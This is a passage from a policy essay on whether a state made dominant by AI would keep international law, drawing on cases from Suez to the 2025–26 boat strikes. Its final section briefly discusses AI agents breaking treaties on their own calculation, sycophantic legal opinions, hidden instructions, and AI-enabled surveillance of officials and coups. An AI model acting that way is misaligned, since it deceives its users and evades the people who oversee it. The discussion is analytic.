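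Several advisers remembered stopping or limiting the use of force. Roberts Owen said that during the Iranian hostage crisis the government decided not to use force against Iran's embassy in Washington, because the secretary of state accepted that Iran's wrongdoing would not justify American wrongdoing. In 1985 American jets diverted an airliner carrying suspects in the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, including the supposed mastermind. On legal advice, Reagan did not authorise the jets to fire if the airliner refused to comply. The plane landed in Italy, and Reagan reluctantly left the suspects to the Italian authorities, who soon let the supposed mastermind leave the country.

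Other successes were temporary. After attacks on the Rome and Vienna airports in December 1985, Abraham Sofaer persuaded the US government not to strike Libya, because it had not yet exhausted peaceful options or warned states that supported terrorists. Less than four months later, after a warning and another bombing, the United States struck Libya with Sofaer's full support.

In 1994 Conrad Harper's office objected to giving Peru's air force live intelligence for shooting down suspected drug planes. The lawyers thought sharing it violated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, and the government reluctantly stopped. Congress then changed American law to permit such help, and the government resumed it. In 2001 the Peruvian air force shot down a plane carrying missionaries, killing an American woman and her baby.

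Scharf acknowledges that the advisers may have remembered selectively, and that he chose which of their remarks to quote. They also had an interest in believing their work mattered. Still, they volunteered many failures. Officials who expected an objection kept the advisers out of decisions on mining Nicaragua's harbours, kidnapping a suspect from Mexico in 1990, and treating prisoners after September 2001. Sofaer privately advised Reagan's officials to keep to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, then had to defend the broad one. Michael Matheson doubted that a lawyer's view would often stop a president from using force on essential security grounds.

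One of the advisers' favourite arguments would be weaker in an AI-dominant state. They warned that other countries would copy any American excuse for breaking a rule, much as Russia cited NATO's bombing of Serbia when it invaded Georgia in 2008. A government that could easily defeat any imitator would have less reason to worry about being copied.

### Did a treaty destroy America's chemical weapons?

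In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, nearly 28,000 tonnes in all, at a cost of roughly $40 billion. This looks like a strong example of a powerful state keeping an expensive promise. The United States still had about a tenth of the stockpile left when it missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012, but it kept going for eleven more years even though nobody imposed a serious penalty.

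The work began before the treaty, however. In 1985, more than seven years before the United States signed the convention, Congress ordered the army to destroy its existing stockpile by 1994. The weapons were ageing and some were leaking. Congress also linked the order to permission to build new chemical weapons that were safer to store. Much of the later delay and expense came from safety problems and local objections to incinerators.

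A better test is what would have happened without the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and reduce their stocks, but each could have kept 5,000 tonnes. The convention required members to destroy everything, including the newer weapons, and to let foreign inspectors watch. It is therefore probably the reason the last few thousand tonnes were destroyed, and it made the destruction programme harder for Congress to abandon when costs rose.

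The case is good evidence that a bureaucracy will finish a job once a treaty and domestic law both require it. It is weaker evidence that a state will obey the law when tempted to break it, because American generals had little use for the weapons by then. An AI-dominant state would find it much harder to destroy the technology that gave it its lead.

### Suez and the lawyers nobody asked

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, began planning to retake it by force. *The Suez file* (2016), a series on the British legal blog Head of Legal, reproduces papers from the attorney general, Reginald Manningham-Buller. On 12 October Manningham-Buller sent the Law Officers' draft legal view to Lord Kilmuir, who as Lord Chancellor was a senior minister. Kilmuir disagreed and wrote a memorandum arguing that force would be legal.

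Eden never asked the Law Officers for advice. Britain and France had secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, which it did on 29 October. The next day Britain and France demanded that both armies withdraw from the canal, as though their only aim were to separate the two sides. On 1 November the attorney general wrote to the foreign secretary, copying Eden, that he was "unable to devise any argument" to justify the demand or the threat of force in international law. Head of Legal (2016) reproduces the letter.

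He did not say so in public. The same day he offered another minister, R. A. Butler, a justification that did not rely on law for that evening's parliamentary debate. He also doubted the claim that British citizens in Egypt were in danger, but Kilmuir used it to defend the operation in the House of Lords. The Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, confirmed on 6 November that his lawyers agreed with the attorney general (Head of Legal, 2017). Fitzmaurice reportedly said later that the Law Officers had "seriously considered" resigning, but they stayed.

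Eden ordered a ceasefire from midnight. By then the pound was falling, and the United States was refusing to support it unless the fighting stopped. The lawyers were right about the law, but external financial pressure ended the war. If Britain had been AI-dominant and had not needed American money, the lawyers' letters would probably have changed nothing.

The Foreign Office did learn from the affair. Franklin Berman, a later Legal Adviser, told Scharf that his colleagues came to treat it as a "cardinal sin" to send ministers a proposal without legal analysis. That practice helps when leaders forget to ask for legal advice, but in 2003 the lawyers faced a prime minister who had asked for it and needed a particular answer.

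### Iraq and the search for a clear answer

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in Resolution 1441. The resolution left unclear whether states could attack if Iraq failed to comply, or whether the Council would first have to decide again. *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the report of John Chilcot's official Iraq Inquiry, reconstructs what the British government's lawyers did next.

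The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith (no relation to the American law professor), told Tony Blair's office at once that he was "not at all optimistic" about a war without a second resolution. Officials formally requested his advice in December but told him not to reply yet. He gave Blair a draft in January, but Blair's office did not let him share it with other ministers.

The Foreign Office lawyers were firmer. On 24 January 2003 their head, Michael Wood, warned the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that using force without the Council's authority would be a crime of aggression. Straw replied, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it", and added that international law was uncertain and no court could settle the point. Lord Goldsmith defended Wood's right to give unwelcome advice. Wood later told the Inquiry that the lack of a court was a reason to follow the law more scrupulously, since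 nobody would correct a mistake.

In February Lord Goldsmith discussed the resolution's history with American officials, who said they would never have accepted a text that required a second vote. In his formal advice to Blair on 7 March, he still said a second resolution was the safest course. But he now thought there was a "reasonable case" that Resolution 1441 could revive the Council's 1990 authorisation of force against Iraq, although a court might well disagree.

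That was not enough for the people who had to carry out the policy. On 11 March Admiral Michael Boyce, head of the armed forces, and the senior government lawyer acting for the civil service asked for a yes or no answer on whether the war would be lawful. Two days later Lord Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that it would be. His argument depended on Iraq having committed further breaches, so his office asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair's office replied that this was his "unequivocal" view, but the Inquiry could not establish what Blair based it on.

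On 17 March the Cabinet received a short statement of the government's legal position that left out the doubts in the advice of 7 March. Ministers showed little interest in questioning it. The invasion began within days. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, Wood's deputy, resigned because she thought the invasion was unlawful.

The Inquiry took no view on whether the war was legal but called the way the government had reached its legal conclusion "far from satisfactory", as Scottish Legal News reported in *Iraq Inquiry*. Hopes for a second resolution had collapsed the day before Lord Goldsmith settled his view, but the Inquiry found no evidence that anyone had told him, so the record does not prove that he gave in to pressure. The lawyers did help to make a second resolution worth seeking, and they left a record that embarrassed the government thirteen years later. But Boyce's demand was the one moment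 when a lawyer's refusal could have kept British troops out of the war, and he received a clear yes in two days.

### The interrogation memoranda

American law makes it a crime for officials to torture people abroad, as the UN Convention against Torture requires. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on a captured al-Qaeda suspect without risking prosecution, and asked OLC what the law allowed. On 1 August OLC's head, Jay Bybee, signed an opinion that John Yoo had largely drafted. It held that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of an injury such as organ failure. It also suggested that the statute could not limit the president's conduct of a war. A second opinion that day approved specific methods, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

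Other government lawyers did object to the treatment of prisoners. At the end of 2002 Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, learned of abuse at Guantánamo Bay and threatened to put his objections in writing. In January Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld suspended the methods Mora had complained about. But in March Yoo gave the Pentagon an opinion much like the first, over protests from senior military lawyers, and in April Rumsfeld approved a revised list of methods.

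Despite his scepticism about international law, Jack Goldsmith decided that the opinions were badly reasoned after he took charge of OLC in October 2003. That December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on the March opinion. In June 2004, after the press had obtained the main 2002 opinion, he withdrew that too and resigned. In December 2004 his successor published a replacement that dropped the comparison with organ failure, but added in a footnote that the methods OLC had already approved would still be legal. In 2005 OLC again approved waterboarding in new secret opinions. President Obama ended reliance on all these opinions in January 2009.

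Bradley and Morrison note that the Justice Department's ethics office found in 2009 that the lawyers who drafted the 2002 opinions had committed professional misconduct. A senior official downgraded the finding to poor judgment the following year. Yoo went back to teaching law, and Bybee was by then a federal judge, so the professional penalties meant to restrain government lawyers were mild.

OLC's authority had helped it to narrow the surveillance programme, but it also made OLC's approval valuable to interrogators who feared prosecution. In a memoir that Scharf quotes, Goldsmith recalls that when he told the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, that past presidents had openly defied the law in emergencies, Gonzales looked at him as if he were crazy. The administration wanted its lawyers to find a way to make its actions legal, which showed a kind of respect for law but did not protect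 the prisoners.

### From the dismissals of 2025 to the boat strikes

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks. A secretary may legitimately want advisers he trusts, but the dismissals also showed other military lawyers that they might lose their posts for giving an unwelcome opinion.

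On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a small boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, killing eleven people. According to members of Congress who saw classified footage, a second strike killed two survivors as they clung to the wreckage. Within a year the military had launched 68 such strikes and killed at least 227 people, according to Mother Jones' *Pete Hegseth's year of blowing up boats* (2026). For most of American history the Coast Guard had treated smuggling at sea as a crime and stopped and searched boats, as MarineLink's *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* explains.

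The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it has designated as terrorist organisations. In an armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Officials also point to the many Americans who die from drug overdoses. Critics reply that smuggling is not an armed attack and that the cartels are not fighting a war against the United States. The UN Human Rights Office has also rejected the description of the campaign as a war.

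OLC set out the full argument in an opinion dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, according to Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*. Lawyers may have given oral advice before the strike. The opinion was still classified in late November 2026, but members of Congress who had read it confirmed that it relied on the armed conflict theory.

The military lawyers' advice is less certain. NBC News, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at the command responsible for the strikes had warned before they began that they might be unlawful killings, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised concerns. No public document shows that the dismissals in February made the strikes possible, and OLC could have overruled the previous military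 lawyers too.

The government's habit of citing the opinion in public had consequences. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, rejected its main grounds for keeping the text secret. He found that the Defense Department had adopted the opinion as its "working law", according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*, and ordered the government to give him the text so that he could decide whether to release it. By then, 70 strikes had killed at least 234 people. The ruling supports Bradley and Morrison's claim that legal justifications can later restrict the government that offers them, but it concerned a document and did not stop the strikes.

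In November 2026 an advocacy group filed a professional complaint against T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, who signed the opinion. A Republican senator had blocked a vote on Gaiser's nomination as a federal judge, but his main objections were that Gaiser was not from Texas and had little trial experience. Common Dreams' *Trump Condemned for 200+ Extrajudicial Killings After Yearlong Murder Spree at Sea* reports that Congress had passed none of the resolutions meant to end the campaign. Bert (2026) argued on 1 December, in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, that Congress could still end the campaign through the annual defence bill.

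The boat strikes are closer to the position of an AI-dominant state than Suez or Iraq, because the dead men's home countries could do little to punish the United States. The administration still wanted a legal opinion, which suggests that the routine of consulting lawyers can survive without foreign pressure, but the opinion it received allowed the strikes to continue.

### When a delay is worth having

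Lawyers in these disputes seldom stopped a determined leader. They were better at delaying an action, as with Libya, or narrowing it, as with surveillance. They also made leaders give reasons, which later judges and inquiries could examine. They sometimes reversed a policy, although it took nearly two years to withdraw the main interrogation opinion and more than six to end reliance on its replacements.

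A later reversal helps only if there is still harm to prevent. A later president could not undo what the prisoners of 2002 had suffered, but could stop interrogators from treating others the same way. An AI-dominant state might consider acts that leave no such opportunity. For example, it could use its lead to disable a rival's nuclear forces and then take permanent control of the rival's government, and a ruling six years later that this had been illegal would come too late to help.

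For an irreversible act, then, delay matters most, and its value depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose each month of legal argument gives a leader a 10 percent chance of dropping the plan. The chance that the plan survives six months is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. If the leader is certain and is only waiting for the paperwork, the delay achieves almost nothing. A leader who feared losing the lead might refuse to wait, and there might be little delay if AI systems did the legal work.

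A government could make its lawyers' refusals more effective by deciding in advance that certain acts need a written legal opinion, which the whole cabinet and some legislators must see, and the agreement of a lawyer whom the leader cannot dismiss. The Iraq Inquiry wanted written advice and wanted the whole cabinet to see it. Requiring a lawyer's agreement is much more demanding, because it would give an unelected official a veto over national security decisions, and leaders would have a strong incentive to appoint someone agreeable. This requirement would also have to be in place before the state became dominant, while its leaders still had reasons to accept limits on themselves.

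## Whether a law-abiding self-image survives dominance

Government lawyers can delay a leader who wants to break international law, but a state will keep the law for long only if enough of its leaders and voters want it to. Dominance could weaken that wish by changing how people see rules. A new leader could also discard the country's law-abiding self-image, whether or not the country had grown stronger. Surveys and experiments offer some evidence on the effect of power. The best evidence on the effect of new leaders is the record of the United States since 1991, when the Soviet Union's collapse left it without a rival.

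### Power and the sense of threat

The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy studies the *sense of state power*, the feeling of control people get from believing their country is stronger than another. He found that people in strong countries felt more threatened, though we might expect them to feel safer.

In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was about to build its first nuclear bomb. All read that there was a 10 percent chance the neighbour would eventually attack them with nuclear weapons. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that a strike on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90 percent chance of success. The others read that the two countries were about equal and that a strike had a 10 percent chance of success. Those who led the more powerful country rated the neighbour about a quarter of a point more threatening on a ten-point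 scale, and they supported a strike more by a similar amount.

Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 Americans in May 2024 and added a weak country whose strike had only a 5 percent chance of success. People who led the powerful country were more supportive of a strike than those who led the weak one, by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. They also believed more strongly that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by about a quarter of a point out of seven, and were more confident that they had judged the threat correctly.

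People in the powerful country read that a strike would probably work, which helps explain the large effect on support for one. It explains less well why they thought worse of the neighbour's intentions, since everyone had the same information about the neighbour, but that effect was small.

Pomeroy found similar patterns outside experiments. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia's power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. He also analysed 300 volumes of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War and found that officials' words for threat were more closely associated with words for American strength than for American weakness. These results are correlations, and fear may have led officials to talk about strength, rather than a sense of strength making them fearful. In separate work, using five surveys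 in the United States, China and Russia and an experiment on Americans, he found that a sense of power made people more hawkish. A reply, *Evolution, Sex and Narcissism* (2024), raises alternative explanations, including the evolutionary origins of how people perceive power.

Pomeroy measured fear and support for force, not respect for law, but his findings still matter for rules with a security exception. The UN Charter, for example, allows states to use force in self-defence, so a leader who sees more threats will see more occasions to invoke that right. The American statute on chemical inspections has a similar exception. If dominance made officials more fearful, they could use such exceptions more often while sincerely believing that they were obeying the law. The findings are much less relevant to rules on tariffs or diplomatic immunity.

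Pomeroy also found that a sense of power made people rely more on intuition. Drawing on earlier psychology, he argues that powerful people pay less attention to others because they depend on them less. Officials in a dominant state might pay less attention to foreign legal objections. But in Peysakhovich and Rand's laboratory games, the habit of cooperation seemed to work through intuition, so relying more on intuition might also help preserve routine compliance.

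### Whether voters mind an illegal policy

Voters could hold leaders to the old self-image if they cared about international law. Political scientists have tested whether they do by telling some people that a policy would break the law and comparing their answers with those of people not told. Michael Tomz reported in 2008 that voters were far more likely to oppose a policy if it would violate international law.

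Geoffrey Wallace's 2013 study used two national surveys in the United States to examine support for torture. Legal commitments reduced support, most of all where the pressure to use torture was greatest. Whether the commitment was formally binding made little difference, while precise rules and enforcement by outsiders mattered more. The role of outside enforcement weakens the case that an AI-dominant state would keep international law, because such a state could ignore the enforcers.

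Adam Chilton, an American law professor, found that information about human rights treaties made Americans somewhat more willing to support limits on solitary confinement. But when he and Mila Versteeg told people in 2016 that torture violated international law or the US Constitution, support for it did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The effect of law on opinion therefore seems to vary with the policy and the wording, even within one country.

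Leaders also tell voters what to think, so a more realistic test is whether a legal message changes opinion when the government backs the policy. Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2019), in *Rulers or Rules?*, ran experiments in the United States, Australia and India on government plans to admit fewer refugees. Messages that the plans probably broke international law reduced support by at most 10 percentage points. They found no evidence that a leader's endorsement significantly changed this effect. The president's endorsement did make American Republicans more likely to believe that the restriction was legal, but it did not raise their support for it.

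A ten-point effect would eliminate the majority for a policy with 55 percent support, but not for one with 70 percent. Real voters would probably change their minds less often, because many would never hear the legal objection, and those who did would also hear the government's answer. *Strategies of Contestation* points out that governments publicly defend alleged breaches to limit the political damage.

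The Republicans' response in *Rulers or Rules?* suggests how a law-abiding self-image could survive while compliance declined. A voter who wants her country to obey the law and trusts her president to say what the law is can support a breach without noticing any conflict.

These experiments also leave open why people object. Some may dislike breaking a promise, while others may expect foreign governments to retaliate, and only the second group would lose its reason to object under AI dominance. A direct test would combine Pomeroy's method with a legal message and tell some people that their country was too strong for anyone to punish. If the legal message still reduced support among those people, that would be good evidence that voters' respect for law does not depend on sanctions.

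### The United States without a rival

After 1991 the United States had no military equal, although Russia could still destroy it with nuclear weapons and other countries could still hurt its trade. A few treaties can show how it behaved, but the choice of treaties could easily decide the answer, so the table below follows a fixed rule. For each of four fields (war, nuclear weapons, trade and climate), it lists the treaty with the widest membership among those that bound the United States for most of the period.

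| Treaty | Conduct in line with it | Conduct that stretched, broke or ended the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Obtained Security Council authority before intervening in Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2011 | Bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without it, invaded Iraq in 2003 on a disputed reading of earlier resolutions, and seized Venezuela's president in January 2026 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Remained a member and cut its stockpile from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 3,700 in 2023 | Has had no agreed limit on its arsenal since its last treaty with Russia expired in February 2026 |
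| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements | Dropped steel tariffs in 2003 after losing a case | Kept later steel tariffs after losing a case in 2022, and blocked appointments to the appeals body |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Belonged to it from the 1990s | President Trump ordered withdrawal in January 2026 |

The rule leaves out treaties the country never joined, such as the landmine ban, and thousands of minor agreements, where the record is probably better because leaders rarely had reason to break them.

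American conduct under the UN Charter does not show a steady decline in respect for law as US power grew. Presidents went to the Security Council when they expected it to agree and sometimes acted without it when they did not. Krisch expects a dominant state to behave much like this, using the law where it helps. But even in 1999 and 2003, the United States and its allies tried to get the Council's support or to base their case on its earlier resolutions.

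The steel cases are easier to compare. In 2003 President George W. Bush withdrew his steel tariffs when the European Union was preparing to retaliate against American exports. In 2018 Trump imposed new ones on grounds of national security and kept most of them even after several trading partners retaliated. President Biden's administration then rejected the WTO ruling of 2022, saying that the organisation could not judge American security. The later administrations, one from each party, were therefore willing to bear retaliation that Bush had avoided, so the change did not depend on Trump alone.

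The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence for legal identity because it suits the United States so well. It allows five countries, including the United States, to have nuclear weapons and forbids other members from acquiring them. The end of the Cold War also gave American generals less use for a huge stockpile.

The decision to leave the climate convention is harder for a sceptic to explain. The convention mostly requires members to report and cooperate, so it is shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues, and leaving it saves little. Its opponents seem to have disliked what it stood for. A government's self-image can therefore be a reason to leave a treaty as well as to keep one.

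### What Trump said in 2026

In January 2026, days after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, New York Times reporters asked Trump whether anything limited his power in the world. He named his own morality and mind. He added that he did not need international law, according to The Irish Times' *‘I don’t need international law’* (2026), which reprinted the New York Times account. When the reporters asked whether his administration had to abide by it, he answered "I do", but said this depended on how one defined international law.

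Trump's answers retain only a little of the law-abiding self-image. He accepted that the law applied but reserved the right to decide what it required.

Trump also said he wanted to own Greenland, a Danish territory, because ownership was "psychologically needed for success" and offered things that a lease or treaty could not. A 1951 treaty already lets the United States reopen military bases there. He was not worried that China would treat the raid on Caracas as a precedent for attacking Taiwan, because he did not expect Xi Jinping to attack while he was president. The fear that other states would copy the United States had been one of former legal advisers' best arguments, but it evidently had little effect on a leader so confident of his own power.

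In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a similar argument to a convention of conservative lawyers. He accused a global elite of using international law to weaken the United States, and warned the International Criminal Court with a line from the Roman general Pompey: "Stop quoting laws to men with swords." The lawyers gave him a standing ovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Rubio sharply criticizes ICC and UN in speech to US lawyers*. Legal training, which Koh and others count on to make officials respect law, does not make every lawyer respect international law.

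Rubio had once spoken differently. As a senator in 2014, he warned that letting Russia take Crimea with few consequences would set a precedent, and he still insists that China obey the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. *Marco Rubio is no statesman* (2026), a critical Los Angeles Times opinion piece, contrasts his speech with President George H. W. Bush's hope in 1990 for "a world where the strong respect the rights of the weak".

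That contrast suggests that power alone did not change the American self-image. The country's lead over other states was greater in the 1990s than in 2026, when China had become a serious competitor. If power directly weakened respect for law, Clinton should have sounded more like Trump. A change of leadership explains the timing better than a delayed effect of power, though a country may need decades of impunity before it stops taking rules seriously.

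The new leaders also had an existing self-image to draw on. Jean Galbraith, an American law professor, notes in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that the Republican Party has long been home to people who doubt the value of international law and organisations. The United States has long had at least two self-images, one as the builder of a legal order and another as a sovereign nation that answers only to its own people, and an election can decide which of them guides policy.

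### Leaving lawfully

On the day of the interview, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them, including the climate convention and several legal bodies, such as the International Law Commission, which helps governments write down and develop international rules. He had already moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and UNESCO. In September, the administration also left a European anti-corruption watchdog, as ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reported.

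Supporters of the withdrawals can answer that leaving an agreement in the way its terms allow does not break the law. The climate convention, for example, allows withdrawal on one year's notice. Galbraith, who strongly opposes the withdrawals, accepts that this exit would be lawful under international law. She also points out that most of the 66 bodies are not treaties or even independent organisations. A state does not break international law if it stops attending the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which is an informal group.

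Whether the president can leave a treaty without Congress is a separate question of American law. Reuters' *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026) quotes experts who, like Koh, think Congress would have to approve the climate exit. According to an analysis in Just Security, the mainstream view is that the president may act alone if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has restricted it. The Justice Department goes further. Lawfare explains that when Congress imposed a waiting period on leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory, the department called this an interference with the president's exclusive authority. A determined president might therefore leave a treaty despite a legal barrier that Congress enacted in advance.

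The defence of lawful exit is sound, but it does not cover everything the administration has done. United Nations members must pay regular dues, and Galbraith notes that the United States is far behind on them. She also thinks the United States breached international law when it seized Maduro and brought him to the country to face criminal charges. Rubio and others defend the operation.

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review, within six months, of every treaty to which the United States was a party, to find out which were contrary to American interests. Officials applying that test judge a treaty by what the country gains from it, which is March and Olsen's logic of consequences. Chayes and Chayes had expected governments to save effort by following existing treaties without recalculating their value, but this government at least tried to recalculate it for all of them. The first results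 were modest, since most of the bodies on the January list were minor and the great majority of American treaties were not on it. Trump described the review as unfinished, so the other treaties may have survived because they suited the country or because officials had not yet reached them.

The administration has also encouraged other countries to leave the International Criminal Court, which the United States never joined, and in October 2026 it sanctioned the Court as an institution. Van den Berg reports in *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* that Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan had all announced their withdrawal by late November, after the American campaign began in July. The Court had criticised Tajikistan for not arresting Vladimir Putin during a visit, so American pressure may not have been decisive in Tajikistan's case. The campaign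 still goes further than earlier American agreements, which asked the Court's members only not to surrender Americans to it.

### The response at home

The day after the interview, the Senate agreed to debate a resolution limiting Trump's use of force in Venezuela. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, thought the president's remark that the United States might remain involved there for years may have helped sway colleagues. Senators could object to a long commitment without caring whether the raid was legal.

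Professional groups objected more directly to the attacks on international law. Scharf (2026) argues in *Standing Up for International Law* that international associations have a vital role in defending it. Such groups can preserve the older self-image among lawyers until a friendlier government takes office, but they cannot make the current government adopt it.

Republicans then lost heavily in the midterm elections of November 2026. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Trump vs. the ICC* takes this as proof that the public does not support a foreign policy that violates international law, but it cites no polling. Voters also had other reasons to be unhappy. ANI's *International law is an instrument to advance their interests* (2026) reported that Rubio acknowledged many Americans were struggling financially. International law is also unlikely to have decided the election, since even a direct message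 about illegality moved opinion by ten points at most in the survey experiments.

A later president could reverse much of this. Galbraith thinks the United States could rejoin whichever of the 66 bodies still exist, and that a president might reuse the Senate's 1992 approval to re-enter the climate convention. She expects it to be much harder to convince other countries that it will stay. An AI-dominant state would have less need to convince them, so its next leaders might not try.

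### China as it grew stronger

China offers a different test because its power grew quickly while the same party remained in government. The most useful cases are commitments it made when it was much weaker that later conflicted with its aims. Choosing only these cases makes China's record look worse than it is, since it leaves out the many rules China has kept without difficulty.

In 1984, when China's economy was about half the size of Britain's, the two countries signed a treaty in which China promised to preserve Hong Kong's way of life for fifty years after the 1997 handover. In 2017, when China's economy was more than four times as large as Britain's, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. Britain replied that it was still in force. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that Britain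 considered a serious breach of the treaty. China denied breaking any obligation and said that Hong Kong was an internal matter.

China's conduct in the South China Sea followed a similar course. In 2002 China and its Southeast Asian neighbours signed a legally non-binding declaration promising self-restraint there. From late 2013, with a far stronger navy and coast guard, China built large artificial islands on disputed reefs, and in 2016 it rejected the ruling in favour of the Philippines.

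In trade, China complied for longer. It lost a WTO case in 2014 over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it ended its export quotas at the start of 2015. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, it began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, citing security. The licensing rules show how useful a security exception becomes to a state that controls something other countries need, though they don't prove a breach, because no WTO panel had ruled on whether they were lawful when China introduced them.

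China's conduct fits the claim that growing power weakens old commitments better than the American record does. But Xi Jinping, who has pursued a more assertive foreign policy than his predecessors, took over in 2012, before most of these changes, so it is hard to separate the effect of power from the effect of a new leader. China has continued to describe itself as a defender of international law even though some of its commitments have weakened during its rise, whereas Trump and Rubio have openly questioned whether the law should restrain the United States.

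## What changes when AI does officials' work

A state's habit of complying with treaties depends on its officials and their procedures. When the president changes, the same desk officer still arranges visas for chemical weapons inspectors, and the same lawyers still review any proposal to turn the inspectors away. An AI-dominant state would have the best AI systems and would probably give them much of this work. Its habit of compliance would then depend on how engineers had built those systems and who could change them.

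### When reconsidering a treaty costs almost nothing

Chayes and Chayes thought officials follow existing treaties partly to avoid the effort of weighing each one afresh. Let c be the cost of reviewing a treaty, p the chance that the review finds a worthwhile breach, and g the gain from that breach. A review pays only if

c < p × g.

Suppose a review of a treaty has a one-in-fifty chance of finding a breach worth $1 million to the government. The review is then worth $20,000 on average. If it would take $100,000 of officials' time, the government has no reason to order it, and the treaty survives because nobody looks for such a breach. If an AI system can do the review for $100, the government has a reason to order one this year and again next year.

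These figures are invented, but a full review would take a lot of work. If each of the roughly 10,000 American agreements that the Chayeses cite took 200 hours of expert time, reviewing them all would occupy about 1,000 people for a year. That workload may help explain why President Trump's treaty review overran its deadline. AI could take over most of this work. Dominance would reduce it further, because a state that others cannot seriously harm can spend less effort predicting how they would respond to a breach.

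By making analysis easier, AI could also change how states break treaties. In *Treaty-Following AI*, the legal researchers Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) warn about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent loyal only to its government might break a treaty without being told to, whenever it calculated that this would help. A government could also use AI to assess each chemical inspection separately and obstruct only those that would find a violation, so its compliance record would still look good.

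The efficiency argument would still hold in part. For many treaties, such as those on air traffic or postal services, an honest review would favor compliance, giving officials a better reason to comply than habit. Leaders also have limited time to act on a review's findings. But treaties that burden the state would lose much of their protection. In the earlier illustration, a treaty would probably last ten years if the yearly chance of a serious proposal to breach it was 5 percent. If AI analysis raised that chance to 50 percent, the treaty's chance of lasting that long would fall to about 0.1 percent.

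### Cheaper legal review

AI would also make legal review easier. Leaders have often avoided legal objections by not consulting their lawyers, as Eden did over Suez. An AI system could check every order before anyone carried it out, including orders too minor to reach a lawyer today. In the case of the Haitian boat, a system with access to all the government's legal opinions would probably have found the one on the twelve-mile limit immediately.

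Some evidence suggests that AI could do this work well. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court case for law students. The arguments received average to superior scores, a few of them nearly perfect. Judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

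That weakness matters because a legal opinion can sound right and still be wrong. When the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned AI models about customary international law, the models correctly described how a lawyer should identify a custom, which is to look for evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires. Further questioning showed that the models had instead searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups.

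Training can make the problem worse. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear and to argue more persuasively without becoming more accurate. Models also give different answers when the wording of a question changes slightly. A leader who wanted to keep inspectors out could therefore keep rephrasing the question until the system produced a favourable opinion, whereas the interrogation memoranda needed a lawyer willing to sign them.

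Consistency has a similar drawback. If every department used the same model for legal advice, officials would all get the same answer, which would help if the answer was sound. But one error, or one hidden instruction from the president's office, would affect the whole government. Today a navy lawyer can object to something the Justice Department has approved.

### When leaders no longer need officials

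No president has ever fully controlled the nearly three million people who work for the American government, because they can delay, misread, or quietly resist instructions. The law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues in a lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, that AI could remove this practical limit on presidential power. AI systems could read officials' messages for signs of dissent. A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his preferences and predict his opinion on matters he had never considered.

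Rozenshtein writes mainly about domestic government, but he describes the same resistance that Koh relies on to keep a state within international law. He suggests that bureaucratic resistance may be what protects the country from tyranny, whereas supporters of a "unitary executive", a presidency with complete control of the executive branch, tend to regard it as a defect.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, extends the point to seizures of power. These have usually needed many people's cooperation, and AI could do those people's work instead. A leader who wants to break a treaty also needs people's cooperation, though on a smaller scale, for tasks such as cancelling visas, and AI could do that work too.

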